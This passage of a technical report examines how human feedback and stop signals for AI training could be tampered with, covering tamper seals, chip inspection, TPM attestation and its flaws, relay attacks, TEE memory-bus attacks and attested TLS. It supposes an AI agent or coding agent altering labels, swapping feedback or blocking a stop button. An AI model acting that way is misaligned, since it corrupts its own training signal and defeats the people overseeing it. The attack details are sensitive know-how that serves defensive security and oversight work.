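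Drimer and colleagues favoured remedies that would make intercepted data less useful without requiring a more tamper-resistant terminal. Banks could issue cards that let the terminal encrypt the PIN, and could stop storing on the chip all the data a thief needs to copy the magnetic strip. These measures protect confidentiality, whereas human feedback must be protected from tampering, so the equivalent would have to make an altered keypress detectable.

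### The disputed server chips

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards made for the US company Supermicro, and that the servers had reached about 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. The magazine cited 17 anonymous sources.

Apple and Amazon denied the story. Supermicro said that it had never found such a chip or heard of one from a customer, and that an outside audit had found none. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt the companies. Two experts quoted by name in the article were sceptical of it. Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

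The Supermicro story remains unproven. Security researchers interviewed by the Intercept considered such an attack feasible, but one of them, Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, pointed out that tampering at the factory is risky for the attacker and that easier methods exist. In the GUNMAN case, the NSA had the implants and could compare an altered typewriter with an ordinary one, part by part. Outsiders trying to assess the Supermicro claims had only anonymous testimony and denials. A company that suspects tampering should keep the device, because without it nobody else can check the claim.

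### Seals and the people who check them

If inspecting a keyboard is expensive and the result soon goes out of date, an obvious response is to inspect it once and then seal it. The seal is supposed to show whether someone has opened the keyboard since, but it does not prevent them from opening it.

Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reported on 13 years of work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. His team found a way to defeat every seal it studied, which means removing the seal and then replacing it, or attaching a counterfeit, without an inspector noticing. Simple methods were usually enough, even against high-tech seals. Johnston also found that cheap countermeasures could nearly always make a seal much better at detecting tampering. Some change the seal itself. Others change its "use protocol", which covers how an organisation buys, stores, attaches,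 records and inspects its seals, and how it trains the people who do this. A seal's effectiveness depends critically on this protocol.

Maneki gives an example of a bad protocol from a separate NSA programme, which supplied tamper-evident packaging for cryptographic keys. In the spring of 1984, an NSA chemist visited the USS Mount Whitney and asked the officer in charge of the keys how he stored them. The officer had taken all the keys out of their protective canister at once, which defeated its purpose. He praised the canisters' plastic bags as good for storing fish bait. The NSA had been handing out such products without teaching anyone to use them, and it later set up a training branch.

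New Jersey's voting machines provide a fuller test of tamper-indicating seals. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, described it on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Poll workers were supposed to write down the seals' serial numbers but forgot about half the time, according to CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*. Without that record, a replacement seal with a different number goes unnoticed. During a lawsuit over the machines in 2008, the state added more seals. Appel, who was no expert on seals, showed that he could defeat them, and the state switched to new ones. He defeated those in a day or two in his basement, according to CITP's *The trick to defeating tamper-indicating seals*, and repeated the demonstration in court. In the abstract of his study, which Schneier (2011) reprinted in *Security Seals on Voting Machines*,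 Appel called the state's protocols "not at all effective".

Johnston testified in the same case that inspecting a seal properly may require removing it to see whether it behaves normally, or comparing it with microscope photographs taken when it was new. Inspectors need separate training for each type of seal. CITP's *What an expert on seals has to say* puts the cost of inspecting the seals on New Jersey's 10,000 machines at more than $100,000 per election, or over $10 a machine. A basic keyboard costs about as much, so for ordinary labelling, replacing keyboards may be cheaper than inspecting their seals properly.

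Seals also need inspectors who are independent of the people they are meant to stop. In CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011), Appel notes that election officials choose and train the inspectors, although the seals should guard against officials too. A developer that buys labels from a supplier is in a similar position if it relies on the supplier's inspectors. A labeller who works from home, with sole access to her keyboard, would have to inspect its seal herself, so the inspection would not protect against tampering by her.

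Polling places in the 1890s secured ballot boxes without seals by having representatives of every party look into the empty box in the morning and stay beside it all day. A developer could do something similar for a stop button or an approval terminal in a control room by having two people from different teams present whenever anyone touches the hardware. This would not work for thousands of labellers working at home.

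Someone must also decide in advance what to do when a seal is broken. Appel suspects that election officials mostly miss broken seals or keep quiet about them, because rerunning an election is so disruptive. Responding is easier for AI developers, who can discard a week of labels and pay for new ones, or leave a suspect approval terminal switched off while someone fetches another.

Johnston also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret as proof that nobody has opened the container. Opening the container erases the secret. With an ordinary seal, a sign of tampering has to last until the inspector arrives, and an intruder can erase that sign or fit a counterfeit seal. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder has no sign to erase and would have to reproduce the lost secret. The parts for one prototype cost less than $8. These seals also show whether an inspector has really done the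 inspection, because he can learn the secret only by opening the container.

### Looking inside the chip

A seal cannot reveal changes made before it was attached. The chip in a keyboard might already differ from its design when it leaves the factory, because most companies that design chips have another company make them.

In 2023 Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Germany and Belgium tested whether they could find such changes with an electron microscope (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*). They used four chips from successive generations of manufacturing, which engineers name by a size in nanometres (smaller is newer). Each chip consists largely of standard cells, small blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. The team could not alter finished chips, so one group made ten changes to the plans for each chip. A second group, which did not know what the changes were, photographed the chips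 and used software to look for differences from the plans.

| Chip | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Time to take the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes to the chips. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Puschner draws "cautious optimism" from the results. The false-alarm rate was low as a share of all cells, but only about one flagged cell in 15 was a real change, so a person would still have to examine hundreds of suspicious spots. Dust caused many of the false alarms. The results for the three older generations of chips are probably more relevant to keyboards, because a keyboard's controller does not need the newest manufacturing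 process.

The changes in this exercise were random, and an attacker would choose them more carefully. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used a better method to compare cells in the same images and detected all 40 changes. But in all four generations they found pairs of cells that perform different functions and look the same, or nearly the same, in these images. Most pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. Better image quality alone would not distinguish them, although more specialised and expensive microscopy might. The researchers recommend that designers identify the lookalike cells in advance and avoid using them, which can be done with little effect on chip size or speed.

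Chip imaging is also limited as a way to check a keyboard because it requires the manufacturer's plans, which a customer rarely has. The NSA faced a milder version of this problem when the embassy's blueprints did not match its machines. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer interviewed by the Intercept, considers it "difficult to impossible" to define a trustworthy reference for a modern server.

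The method also destroys the chip, so an inspector can examine a few keyboards from a batch and draw conclusions about the rest, but can never examine the one that someone will use. One sample may be enough if a factory has altered every chip in the batch, but if someone has intercepted and altered one keyboard out of a thousand, an inspector who tests ten has a 1% chance of picking it.

### Devices that owners can inspect

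The engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has developed a technique for seeing the silicon inside a packaged chip. *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips* notes that the technique lacks the resolution to examine individual cells. It might reveal a counterfeit chip with a quite different layout, but it would not reveal one swapped cell.

Huang has also designed devices that leave less to inspect. His Precursor is a handheld computer with a small built-in keyboard. Its main processor runs on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the owner configures after buying it. The chip's manufacturer cannot know where a particular owner's circuits will lie, which makes it harder to plan a change that would affect them. The same chip reads the keys directly, so the keyboard has no separate controller where something could be hidden. The owner still has to trust the programmable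 chip and the software that configures it.

The Soviets applied a cruder version of this idea in their own embassies. They banned electric typewriters for classified documents, and they shipped manual typewriters in diplomatic pouches and stored them in sealed containers. Similarly, when feedback is a single decision, such as stop or continue, a plain switch with two visible wires is easier to inspect than a keyboard. The switch contains no software, though the equipment that reads it still needs checking.

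Most keyboards contain software, and physical inspection can't establish what it does. X-rays show a controller chip's package and wiring, which look the same whether or not someone has altered its firmware. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky Lab announced that it had found malicious hard drive firmware made by a hacking operation known as the Equation Group. Even perfect X-rays of a drive with this firmware would have looked like those of an ordinary drive. To check firmware, an inspector would have to read it out of the chip and compare it with a trusted copy, or rely on attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software that a machine has loaded.

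## What can a trusted platform module prove about a feedback computer?

In most modern computers, the trusted platform module (TPM) can sign such a statement. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, while others, called firmware TPMs, are programs that run in a protected part of the main processor. Windows 11 requires a TPM of either kind, so a labeller with a recent Windows computer probably has one.

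A TPM stores measurements that other software sends it, in a form that nobody can later rewrite, and signs them on request. It does not inspect the computer itself.

### Measured boot

When a computer starts, the motherboard's firmware runs a small program called the boot loader, which starts the operating system. In measured boot, each of these programs computes a hash of the next one, called a measurement, and sends it to the TPM before handing over control.

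The TPM stores measurements in 24 registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only ask the TPM to combine the current value with a new measurement:

new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function and || means joining the two values end to end. A register returns to its starting value only when the TPM resets, which should happen only when the computer restarts.

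A toy hash with two-digit values shows the effect. It puts the old value and the measurement side by side as a four-digit number, divides that by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00.

| Component | Measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement if someone has altered the boot loader | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Boot loader | 17 | 43 | 58 | 84 |
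| Operating system | 86 | 21 | 86 | 47 |

The operating system is the same in both cases, but the final value is 47 instead of 21. The final value also depends on the order of the measurements. If the operating system were measured before the boot loader, the three original measurements would give 62.

The altered boot loader could send a false measurement of the operating system, but it can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware sent that before the boot loader ran. With the toy hash, it could bring the register back to 21 by sending one more measurement, 74. A real hash function makes such a number impractical to find.

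Nothing runs before the first piece of code to measure it, so that code has to be part of the root of trust. If someone can replace it, every later measurement may be false.

An AI developer's server can check a labeller's computer by sending it a fresh random number. The TPM signs this number together with the register values, which produces a *quote*. The computer returns the quote with an event log, which lists the individual measurements. The server checks the signature and the random number, recomputes the register values from the log, and compares each measurement with a list of approved components.

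The random number guards against replayed quotes only if the server checks it. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports that sample code from Veraison, an open-source project for checking attestations, has a weakness in this step.

Many computers that use measured boot also use secure boot, a different mechanism that stops any component from starting unless it has a valid digital signature. Measured boot lets everything start, including malicious software, and leaves whoever reads the record to decide whether to trust the computer. Wisehart (2026) points out in *Remote Attestation* that measured boot can therefore reveal a malicious driver with a valid signature, which secure boot would let through.

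The record is useful only if a failed check has consequences. Wisehart describes companies refusing network credentials to a computer with the wrong values, or having the TPM release the disk's encryption key only when the values are right. An AI developer could similarly set aside labels and approvals from a computer that fails the check. It should still act on a stop signal from that computer, because a false stop usually does less harm than a missed one.

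### Endorsement and attestation keys

Anyone can generate a key and sign a list of register values with it, so the server needs to know that the key belongs to a TPM. The manufacturer gives each TPM an *endorsement key*, with a certificate showing that it belongs to a genuine device. But the endorsement key normally only decrypts messages, so, as *Peacock* (2026) explains, the TPM has to generate a separate *attestation key* to sign quotes. With this key, the TPM signs only statements it has produced itself, so malicious software can't get it to sign a fake quote.

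The server must then confirm that both keys belong to the same TPM. It encrypts a secret with the public half of the endorsement key and sends the result to the computer. Only a TPM with the private half can recover the secret, and it should do so only if it also holds the attestation key the server is checking. Neither private key has to leave the TPM.

### Knowing which values to expect

Comparing the measurements with approved values is often the hardest part. In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) ran Linux in a virtual machine and recorded everything the system sent to a simulated TPM. This gave them a second record to compare with the event log, which normally comes from the computer under examination. Replaying an event log can show that it matches the registers, but not that the computer measured everything it should have.

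A study of systemd, the software that starts and manages services on many Linux systems, examined versions from 2020 to 2025. It found that different systems used the TPM in very different ways and that some changes in behaviour were undocumented. On some systems with encrypted disks, the measurements were too inconsistent for reliable attestation, so a server checking such a computer might reject it even though nobody had tampered with it.

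Updates also cause trouble, because new firmware has a new hash. Wisehart calls measuring every step of start-up across an organisation "a tremendous undertaking". A developer could probably manage it for a dozen identical approval terminals. It would be much harder with thousands of labellers' own computers, which have different firmware and updates.

### What the registers leave out

If a labeller's computer passes every check, the developer has good evidence that its firmware, boot loader and operating system were the approved ones when it started. But the registers normally contain nothing about her keyboard's controller chip, the cable or the screen. If someone had replaced her keyboard with one that turned a B into an A, the register values would be the same.

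The measurements also normally cover only start-up. A malicious browser extension installed later leaves them unchanged, and so does an attack on a program that is already running. Some systems keep measuring programs as they load, but the hash of a program's file can't show what happens to the program in memory afterwards. Wisehart leaves attacks after start-up to security monitoring software. Attestation can help by showing that the monitoring software was there when the computer started.

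A matching hash shows which program the computer loaded, but it doesn't show that the program is safe. For example, an approved operating system still has the expected hash if it contains a serious security flaw.

### Can a keyboard identify itself?

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standard extends the same idea to individual devices. A computer sends a device a random number, and the device signs it with a private key. A certificate links that key to the manufacturer. The device can also send signed measurements of its own firmware. An industry group, the Distributed Management Task Force, developed the protocol. It became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

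de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026), in *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, tried this on a simulated computer with a keyboard, a mouse and a flash drive. Its firmware authenticated each device during start-up and refused to use any that failed. It also added the results to the TPM's registers, so a remote server could in principle check the keyboard as well as the operating system. The extra work was modest, about 13% more processor instructions and 8% more processor cycles during start-up.

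The protection did not cover the operating system, though. Linux could later activate a device that the firmware had refused, a problem de Freitas and colleagues left to future work.

Ordinary keyboards do not appear to use SPDM in 2026. De Freitas and colleagues had to simulate theirs because, they wrote, no hardware with SPDM was commercially available. That claim may be too broad for other components, since wolfSSL's *Announcing SPDM Support in wolfTPM* describes software for using the protocol with TPM chips from two manufacturers. But Poirier (2025), in *PCI Device Authentication & Encryption*, writes that current Linux work concentrates on PCIe, which connects graphics cards and fast drives inside a computer. Keyboards usually connect by USB.

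USB has its own authentication standard. IEC's *Universal Serial Bus interfaces for data and power* (2018) specifies how a computer can check a USB-C product's identity, but not what the computer should do with the result. Manufacturers do not have to support the standard, as PC Gamer's *An update to the USB-C spec aims to protect systems* noted when the industry launched its authentication programme. A developer who insisted on authenticated keyboards would probably have to commission them.

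Such keyboards would be harder to swap for altered ones, and a change to their firmware could show up in the measurements. They would not expose every implant, because a component that changed the signal between the keys and the controller chip would leave the chip's firmware and private key untouched.

### How TPMs have failed

A server that accepts a quote relies on the assumptions that only the TPM can use its keys and that the TPM's registers reflect what the computer loaded. Researchers have found cases where each assumption fails.

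**Weak keys.** In October 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues disclosed in *ROCA* that a software library in Infineon's security chips generated RSA keys with a structure that made it practical to compute the private key from the public one. (RSA is widely used for encryption and digital signatures.) The flaw affected chips made since at least 2012, including some with security certificates. The researchers had confirmed about 760,000 weak keys, and their full paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. Breaking a 2048-bit key would have cost between $20,000 and $40,000. That is too much to spend on corrupting one ordinary label, but perhaps not on forging an important approval.

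Nemec and colleagues found the flaw by studying the statistics of a large number of keys, without opening a chip or seeing its code. They told Infineon in February and waited eight months before going public, while manufacturers prepared updates. Owners could test their own keys for the same pattern that identified weak ones. If a key was weak, they could update or replace the device and generate new keys, or switch to elliptic-curve keys, a different type that the flaw did not affect.

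**Timing leaks.** *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) showed that the time some TPMs took to sign a message depended on secret numbers, so an attacker could work out the private key by timing signatures. The leak affected Intel's firmware TPM and a chip from STMicroelectronics, and the researchers wrote that hundreds of thousands of computers had such TPMs. In one test, they recovered a server's key over a local network.

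The STMicroelectronics chip had passed a certification that explicitly required resistance to timing attacks. As with the British payment terminals, the certificate was poor evidence of that resistance. Intel traced its flaw to an outdated version of its cryptographic library and released a firmware update in November 2019. STMicroelectronics produced a new version of its chip, which the researchers tested and found resistant.

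Jacob, Werling and colleagues showed in *faulTPM* (2023) that interfering with the voltage of some AMD processors could expose everything stored in their firmware TPMs. They needed two to three hours of physical access to a computer, and they confirmed the full attack on three systems. AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* lists its Zen 1 to Zen 3 processors as affected. No software update fully repairs them, because the weakness lies in hardware and permanent code, so an owner who needs protection from this attack has to replace the processor.

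Neowin's *faulTPM* quotes AMD's response that physical attacks are "typically outside the scope" of its processors' protections. That may be reasonable for a home computer, but someone who wanted to tamper with feedback might well be able to spend an afternoon with the machine, for example while it was in transit to the labeller.

**Unprotected links.** A separate TPM chip exchanges messages with the processor over wires on the motherboard, and in many computers those messages are unprotected. By 2007, researchers had shown that someone with physical access could listen to this link, which threatens any secrets that pass over it. They had also shown that some TPMs could be reset while the computer kept running. An attacker could then replace the real measurements with false ones, which directly undermines attestation. Firmware TPMs avoid the exposed wires but depend on the security of the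 processor, as the AMD case shows. Another remedy is to authenticate and encrypt the link, and SPDM support for TPM chips is a step towards this.

**Bugs in shared code.** The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that defines how TPMs work, publishes sample code that many manufacturers build on, so one mistake can reach many products. Two memory errors in this code became public in 2023. Another, in 2025, could let an attacker read data stored in a TPM or stop it working. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* says that AMD's firmware TPM was affected and describes the company's updates.

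The disclosures of August 2026 concern attestation more directly. Intel researchers reported two flaws in the sample code. The first arose because the code did not properly separate keys from other data in the TPM's memory. A TPM could therefore certify that it was protecting a key that was really outside it, and an attacker could use that key to sign false quotes. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) states that this flaw affects every version of the code up to version 184, from 2025. The second flaw was a timing leak in RSA decryption.

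It is still unclear how many computers these flaws affected. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), last revised on 12 August, listed AMD and Intel as affected, four other organisations as not affected, and 31 as unknown.

Manufacturers have released fixes, but installing them takes time. Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) explains that TPM updates are infrequent and usually need work from both the TPM's maker and the computer's maker. In the meantime, the server can defeat the first flaw by changing how it checks attestation keys, and avoid the second by moving from RSA to elliptic-curve keys. The guidance also recommends checking TPMs repeatedly, since someone might be able to reinstall the old firmware. TPMs that support a feature introduced in March 2025 can prove which firmware they run, using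 a key that changes with each update.

Keeping a feedback computer in a locked room offers some protection against voltage faults and tampering with wires, but none against the 2026 flaws, which software with administrator rights can exploit without physical access. A developer should therefore not let an AI agent administer the computer on which people approve the agent's actions, even if that computer passes attestation.

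### Which machine signed the quote?

A valid TPM quote does not prove to the person in front of a computer that the TPM is inside that computer. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose the person checks the quote with a simple device she trusts, such as a key fob. The certificate shows only that a genuine TPM signed the quote. Malicious software on the computer could pass her device's random number to an attacker's machine that runs approved software, then return that machine's quote, and every check would succeed. Parno named this relay attack the cuckoo attack.

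He expressed the problem in formal logic. Among his rules are these:

- A TPM in a physically secure computer is trustworthy.
- A TPM in a computer that is not physically secure is untrustworthy.
- A computer containing a trustworthy TPM is trustworthy, and one containing an untrustworthy TPM is not.
- If a computer reports that a certain TPM is installed in it, then it is.

Suppose the person knows that nobody has physically tampered with her computer, but malicious software on it reports that the attacker's TPM is installed there. The rules then imply that her computer is both trustworthy and untrustworthy. Parno proposes replacing the last rule, because it relies on a report from the computer that the person is trying to check. She needs another way to learn which TPM is inside.

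Disconnecting the computer from the network doesn't solve the problem. An attacker who physically controls a TPM may be able to extract its private key, and malicious software with a copy of the key could imitate that TPM without any connection. Timing the reply doesn't work either, because the TPMs of the time took half a second or more to sign, so the short delay from relaying the request to another machine would go unnoticed. Removing all malicious software first would help, but the person wanted attestation to find out whether there was any.

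Parno compared several ways to establish a reliable connection to the right TPM:

| Remedy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A new port wired directly to the TPM | Leaves little room for user error and requires no secrets | Manufacturers would have to agree on it and build it |
| An existing port, such as USB | Needs no new hardware | Software on the computer controls the connection |
| A button that starts a trusted checking program | Malicious software can't press it | Needs new hardware, and the person must press it before connecting her device |
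| A barcode on the case containing a hash of the TPM's identity | Easy to photograph | Someone could replace the barcode, and the phone must be trustworthy |
| The same hash printed as letters and digits | Works without a camera | The person must enter a long string correctly |
| Firmware that displays the TPM's identity after a restart | Needs no special equipment | She can't tell whether the firmware is trustworthy |
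| A certificate from a third party linking the TPM to a particular computer | Needs no new hardware | The third party must first solve the same problem |

He judged the dedicated port the most secure, but thought the printed string the best of the remedies that might realistically be adopted.

An organisation that owns its computers has an easier task because its staff can record each TPM's public key during setup, and the server can later reject quotes from any other TPM. The staff then act as the third party in Parno's comparison, so the record is only as reliable as their control of the computer during setup. This method would suit an approval terminal that stays in one guarded room. A labeller working at home on her own computer would have to report the key herself, and a dishonest one could report a different computer's key.

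Recording the key also solves only the server's side of the problem. The person at the approval terminal still needs to know that she is using the computer whose key the staff recorded, and a quote can't show whether a keystroke came from a person or a program.

### AI cryptanalysis and attestation keys

Attestation also depends on the mathematics behind digital signatures. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a much faster attack on a signature scheme called HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard intended to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from consideration.

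The expected work of recovering a private key for a small version of HAWK fell from about 2^64 operations to about 2^38, a factor of roughly 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but would have needed keys twice as long to regain their intended security.

None of this breaks the keys in today's TPMs. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack exploits a symmetry particular to that scheme. TPMs generally sign quotes with RSA or elliptic-curve keys, which rest on different mathematics that experts have studied for decades. But the HAWK result weakens the argument that a scheme must be safe because experts have failed to break it. Other schemes have also been broken. The Hacker News (2026) describes a test of 191 cryptanalysis tasks in which each of five AI models broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes.

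A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Version 185 of the TPM specification, from March 2026, adds algorithms meant to resist such attacks, but it does not change the TPMs already in people's computers. A forged attestation quote is useful only while a server still accepts that kind of key, unlike an encrypted message, which someone can record today and decrypt years later. A developer who can switch to new keys in time therefore loses little if the old ones later become breakable.

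Flaws in how manufacturers implement cryptography are a more immediate concern than flaws in the mathematics. The weak Infineon keys, the timing leaks and the bugs in the shared code all came from faulty implementations of sound algorithms. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. The same ability could help TPM makers find their own mistakes before attackers do, but they would still have to get the fixes onto TPMs that rarely receive updates.

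## Can remote attestation protect the servers that receive feedback?

A label that leaves the labeller's computer unaltered still has to pass through a server. The AI developer may rent that server from a cloud company or let the data supplier run it. A TPM could sign a record of what the server loaded at start-up, but an administrator who controls the running machine could still change labels in the server's memory.

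Chip makers designed trusted execution environments (TEEs) to keep that administrator out. A TEE is a protected area of a processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine and can attest to what runs in it. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others.

### Putting the label server inside a TEE

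A program called the hypervisor runs the virtual machines on a server. Ordinarily it can read and change everything in their memory, and so can anyone who controls it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD's design removes that power. Suppose a developer wants a virtual machine to receive labels, check them and pass them to a database. The protection works like this:

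1. A small separate processor on the AMD chip, the secure processor, generates a random encryption key for the virtual machine. The hypervisor never receives this key.
2. The secure processor computes a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents.
3. While the virtual machine runs, the chip encrypts everything it writes to main memory and decrypts it on the way back. Other circuits detect attempts by the hypervisor to swap pieces of memory or put back old ones.
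4. When somebody asks for proof, the secure processor signs a report containing the hash and a short piece of data that the virtual machine supplies, such as the asker's random number.
5. The signing key derives from values that AMD fixed in the chip during manufacturing. A chain of certificates, each vouching for the next, links the key to AMD.

The labeller's computer can check the signature and certificates, compare the hash with the one for the approved label server, and send the label only if they match. Unlike with a TPM's record of start-up, the computer needs no information about the hypervisor or the cloud company's other software, and that software is no longer part of the trusted computing base.

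Reward models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need protection too. NVIDIA offers a service that checks a signed report from the GPU and measurements from the main processor's TEE against known-good values. The model's owner can withhold the model's decryption key until both pass.

### What the designs trust

Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. A user has to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and handling of keys, and also has to trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. In a cloud data centre, the host usually runs the hypervisor as well. The design is therefore meant to protect users from cloud company staff who log in to the server, but it relies on those same staff not to tamper with the hardware.

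Like a TPM's quote, the report shows which code the machine loaded, but not whether the code is correct. If an AI coding agent wrote a label server that swapped a few labels, and a developer approved it without noticing the swaps, the TEE would protect that program from interference too.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't guarantee that the program keeps running. The hypervisor can pause or end a virtual machine at any time, so someone who controls the hypervisor can delay labels or block a stop signal without breaking any encryption. A developer who routes a stop button through a TEE should make the AI system halt when the server stops responding.

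The protection also ends where data leaves the processor and its memory. Disk encryption would hide a database of labels from the host, but the common kinds don't reliably detect changes, so the label server should sign its records. It also needs a count of them that the host can't reset. Otherwise, the host could restore an older database whose signatures are still valid.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

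Main memory sits outside the processor, on modules that plug into slots, and data travels between the two over wires called the memory bus. In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that used an interposer, a device fitted on these wires.

| Attack | Type of memory | TEEs affected | What an attacker could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the current server standard | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Cryptographic keys, including some that sign attestation reports |
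| Battering RAM | DDR4, the previous standard | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Secrets in protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | A key that signs attestation reports |

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a common cause. The affected processors encrypt memory deterministically:

stored value = E(key, address, data)

If the key, address and data are the same, the encrypted value stored in memory is the same. Suppose a label server writes each new label, A or B, to the same address, and nothing else in that block of memory changes. For the labels A, A, B, A, someone watching the memory bus might see 91, 91, 3d, 91. She can't decrypt these values, but she can tell that the third label differed from the others. If she learns one label some other way, she knows all four. TEE.fail applied the same principle to cryptographic keys. Battering RAM exposed secrets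 differently, by making several memory addresses lead to the same physical location.

AMD had already added a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted contents of memory, but it did not stop a device attached to the memory bus from reading them. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying they extracted keys from AMD machines with this feature, and attestation keys from some fully updated machines that had trusted status.

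The loss of an attestation key is the most serious of these results for human feedback. Someone with the key can sign a false report that an unprotected computer is a TEE running the approved label server, and then change the labels it receives. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys could also compromise NVIDIA's GPU protections, and the researchers ran GPU work outside a TEE while still passing NVIDIA's attestation.

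Intel's TEEs are more exposed to key theft than AMD's because they keep the attestation key in main memory, while AMD's key stays inside the secure processor. However, Asad and colleagues mention that researchers extracted the secret underlying AMD's key from the first generation of SEV-SNP chips by combining firmware flaws.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

All three attacks required someone to install a device inside the server. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, and hobbyists could have bought it second-hand.

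AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's advisory also treats them as out of scope. Asad and colleagues defend this position, arguing that the attacks confirm the designers' assumption that the physical host has to be trustworthy.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) reply in *Proof of Cloud* that a remote user cannot check this assumption. The attestation report identifies a genuine chip and its software, but not the chip's location, so a machine in a guarded data centre and one on an attacker's workbench can produce equally valid reports. The company that rents out the server may know where it is, but its customers don't.

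This objection seems right for human feedback. If an AI developer runs the label server in its own building, it can reasonably rely on locks and guards to prevent the physical attacks. If a data supplier runs the server, the developer relies on attestation because it can't watch the supplier, and the supplier's staff have the physical access that the chip makers exclude from their threat models.

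The exclusion matters less when the adversary is an AI system that acts through software. An agent with administrator rights on the host machine is in much the same position as a malicious hypervisor, which TEEs do defend against. It would need a person to open the server before it could mount one of the 2025 attacks.

### Attestation and encrypted connections

A labeller's computer also needs to verify that the machine it is connected to produced the attestation report. Otherwise an impostor could forward a report from a genuine TEE and receive the labels itself, much as in Parno's relay attack on TPMs.

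Attested TLS tries to prevent this. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections, begins with a handshake in which the two computers agree on keys. Many designs for attested TLS send the TEE's report during this handshake, an approach called intra-handshake attestation.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several colleagues examined these designs with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways an attacker on the network could defeat it. They found that the designs allowed relay attacks, and also diversion attacks, in which a connection meant for one server ends at another, compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes diversion to the protocol's focus on software integrity rather than server location.

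*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) examines seven ways of tying a report to a connection and concludes that all of them allow relay attacks. In each, the signed report includes a random number from the client, a value computed early in the handshake, the server's public key, or a combination of these.

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) attributes the flaw to timing. During the handshake, the TEE has to produce its report before the computers have the key that will encrypt the application's data, so the report can't refer to that key. Labels are application data, which means they are encrypted with that key.

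Sardar's group has proposed a stronger binding that ties the report to the keys protecting the handshake. They doubt that any method working only inside the handshake can also tie the report to the keys protecting the data.

### What CVE-2026-33697 covers

CVE-2026-33697 is a publicly known security flaw that allows relay attacks on Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs. According to its official title, the attack uses "extracted ephemeral TLS keys", so an attacker must first obtain the temporary private key that the server uses for its TLS connections and must also be able to intercept the connection.

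That is a demanding condition, since a leaked private key also weakens ordinary TLS. But users add attestation partly to avoid relying on the server's operator to keep keys safe, and Sardar argues that a protocol that fails once the key leaks gives "a false sense of security".

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) notes that a key may also be predictable because of bad random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. The paper says this does not prove that any particular attested TLS product has been compromised.

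The same draft lists other affected software:

- Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July 2026 for Contrast, its software for protecting cloud workloads.
- Privasys acknowledged the flaw in July. In September it archived two implementations of the old method and moved to attestation after the handshake.
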